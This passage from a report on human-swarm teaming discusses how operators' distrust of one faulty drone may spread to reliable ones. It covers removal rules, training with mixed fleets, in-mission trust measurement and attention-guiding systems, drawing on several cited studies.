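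Removing the faulty drone ends the errors that might keep renewing distrust in the others. It also prevents an operator from trusting drone 1 too much. In the example, however, removal loses 70 correct labels, unless another drone can cover the same area or drone 1 can do work that doesn't depend on its sensor.

The closest test is *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which simulated swarms of drones that behaved badly because of internal faults or outside disturbances such as wind. When the swarm's behaviour was corrected, trust rose above the level for a faulty swarm but stayed below the level for a normal one. Correcting a fault can therefore restore some trust without an apology or explanation. But the results describe trust in the whole swarm, so they don't show whether people had lost trust in the healthy drones. Trust may have recovered only partly because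 distrust lingered, or because people correctly saw that the corrected swarm still performed a little worse than a normal one.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that even two errors made people less willing to give a robot more work. It recommends switching the robot to a safer fallback, or requiring human confirmation, once its errors reach a threshold, but the threshold has not been tested. The table shows how one possible rule, removing a drone after two errors in its first ten labels, would affect drones of different reliability.

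| Drone's reliability | Chance that the rule removes it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The rule works well when drones are either very good or very poor, but it would remove about a quarter of drones that are right 90% of the time, many of which may be worth keeping. It also works only if someone discovers the errors. Removing drone 1 could create false confidence if the remaining drones share its fault and the operator assumes the problem is gone.

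### Training with mixed fleets

Trainees could practise with fleets in which one drone is much less reliable than the rest. They would see how a faulty drone compares with reliable ones, and that the reliable drones' labels stay correct. The plant studies suggest that long practice helps people trust each aid separately, but no experiment has compared training on mixed fleets with ordinary training and then measured how far distrust spreads.

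According to Cantwell, Air Force officials regard repetition as the main way to build trust. Pilots repeatedly watch the software work correctly in different situations. But if it nearly always succeeds in training, they may learn to trust every drone too much. Grindley and colleagues recommend training pilots on degrees of failure in sensors, communications and flight controls. In a mixed fleet, one drone's labels could get gradually worse as it enters fog, instead of failing all at once.

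If drone 1 is always the faulty one in training, trainees may learn only to distrust drone 1, so instructors should vary which drone fails, when it starts to fail, and whether it gives false alarms or misses. If every fault affects a single drone, trainees will learn to assume that faults never have a shared cause, so some sessions should include a fault in software the drones share, ideally about as often as such faults occur in the real fleet. Trainees could then practise checking a small sample from each drone before deciding how many of the drones to distrust.

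### Measuring trust and guiding attention during a mission

An instructor or an adaptive display needs a measurement of an operator's trust before correcting it. Hartzler and colleagues developed a way to measure trust without pausing the mission. Their 28 participants directed four or eight drones in a simulated search for tornado survivors, while the system suggested flight paths that alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants could update a numerical trust rating at any time. When they reported high trust, they were more likely to behave in trusting ways, such as accepting a suggestion without checking it.

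Scielzo and Lin put a five-point version on their cockpit tablet, which blinked if the pilot hadn't entered a rating for 45 seconds. Ratings averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the others. They correlated fairly well (0.59) with scores on a questionnaire given after each mission. But only the questionnaire scores were significantly related to how accurately participants identified targets and how often they followed recommendations.

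In both studies, one rating covered all the system's recommendations, so it can't show whether distrust spread from one component to others. Rating all four drones every 45 seconds would require 80 ratings in a 15-minute mission and seriously distract the pilot. The pilot could instead rate one drone at a time on the tablet, returning to each every three minutes, but these ratings might miss a quick change in trust. Scielzo and Lin also recorded heart rate, which shifted slightly around the feedback messages. Recording it takes no effort from the pilot, but heart rate can't show which drone caused the shift.

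A record of which labels the operator checks is already specific to each drone, and collecting it doesn't require asking the operator anything. It may also predict behaviour better than trust ratings do. In Ranes and colleagues' experiment, the aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. However, they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high, so an operator who checks less may just be busy rather than more trusting. Comparing checks across drones at the same moment would partly solve this problem, because a heavy workload should reduce checking of all of them.

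A system can also guide attention directly. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* describes a test by Kyle Smith and Thomas Schnell during live combat manoeuvres. Pilots did other combat tasks while monitoring simulated autopilots that seemed to be flying the aircraft. With an attention-calibration system, they performed better, reported less workload and trusted the autopilot more. More trust is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before. The test also did not involve several drones of unequal reliability.

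For a fleet, such a system could direct each check to the label with the highest expected harm, which is the chance that the label is wrong multiplied by the harm an error would do. A label from drone 1 with a 30% chance of being wrong would normally come before one from drone 2 with a 1% chance, unless an error in drone 2's label would do more than 30 times as much harm. The system would direct checks sensibly even if the operator's distrust had spread, but if it underestimated drone 2's error rate, it would steer the operator away from the labels that most needed checking.
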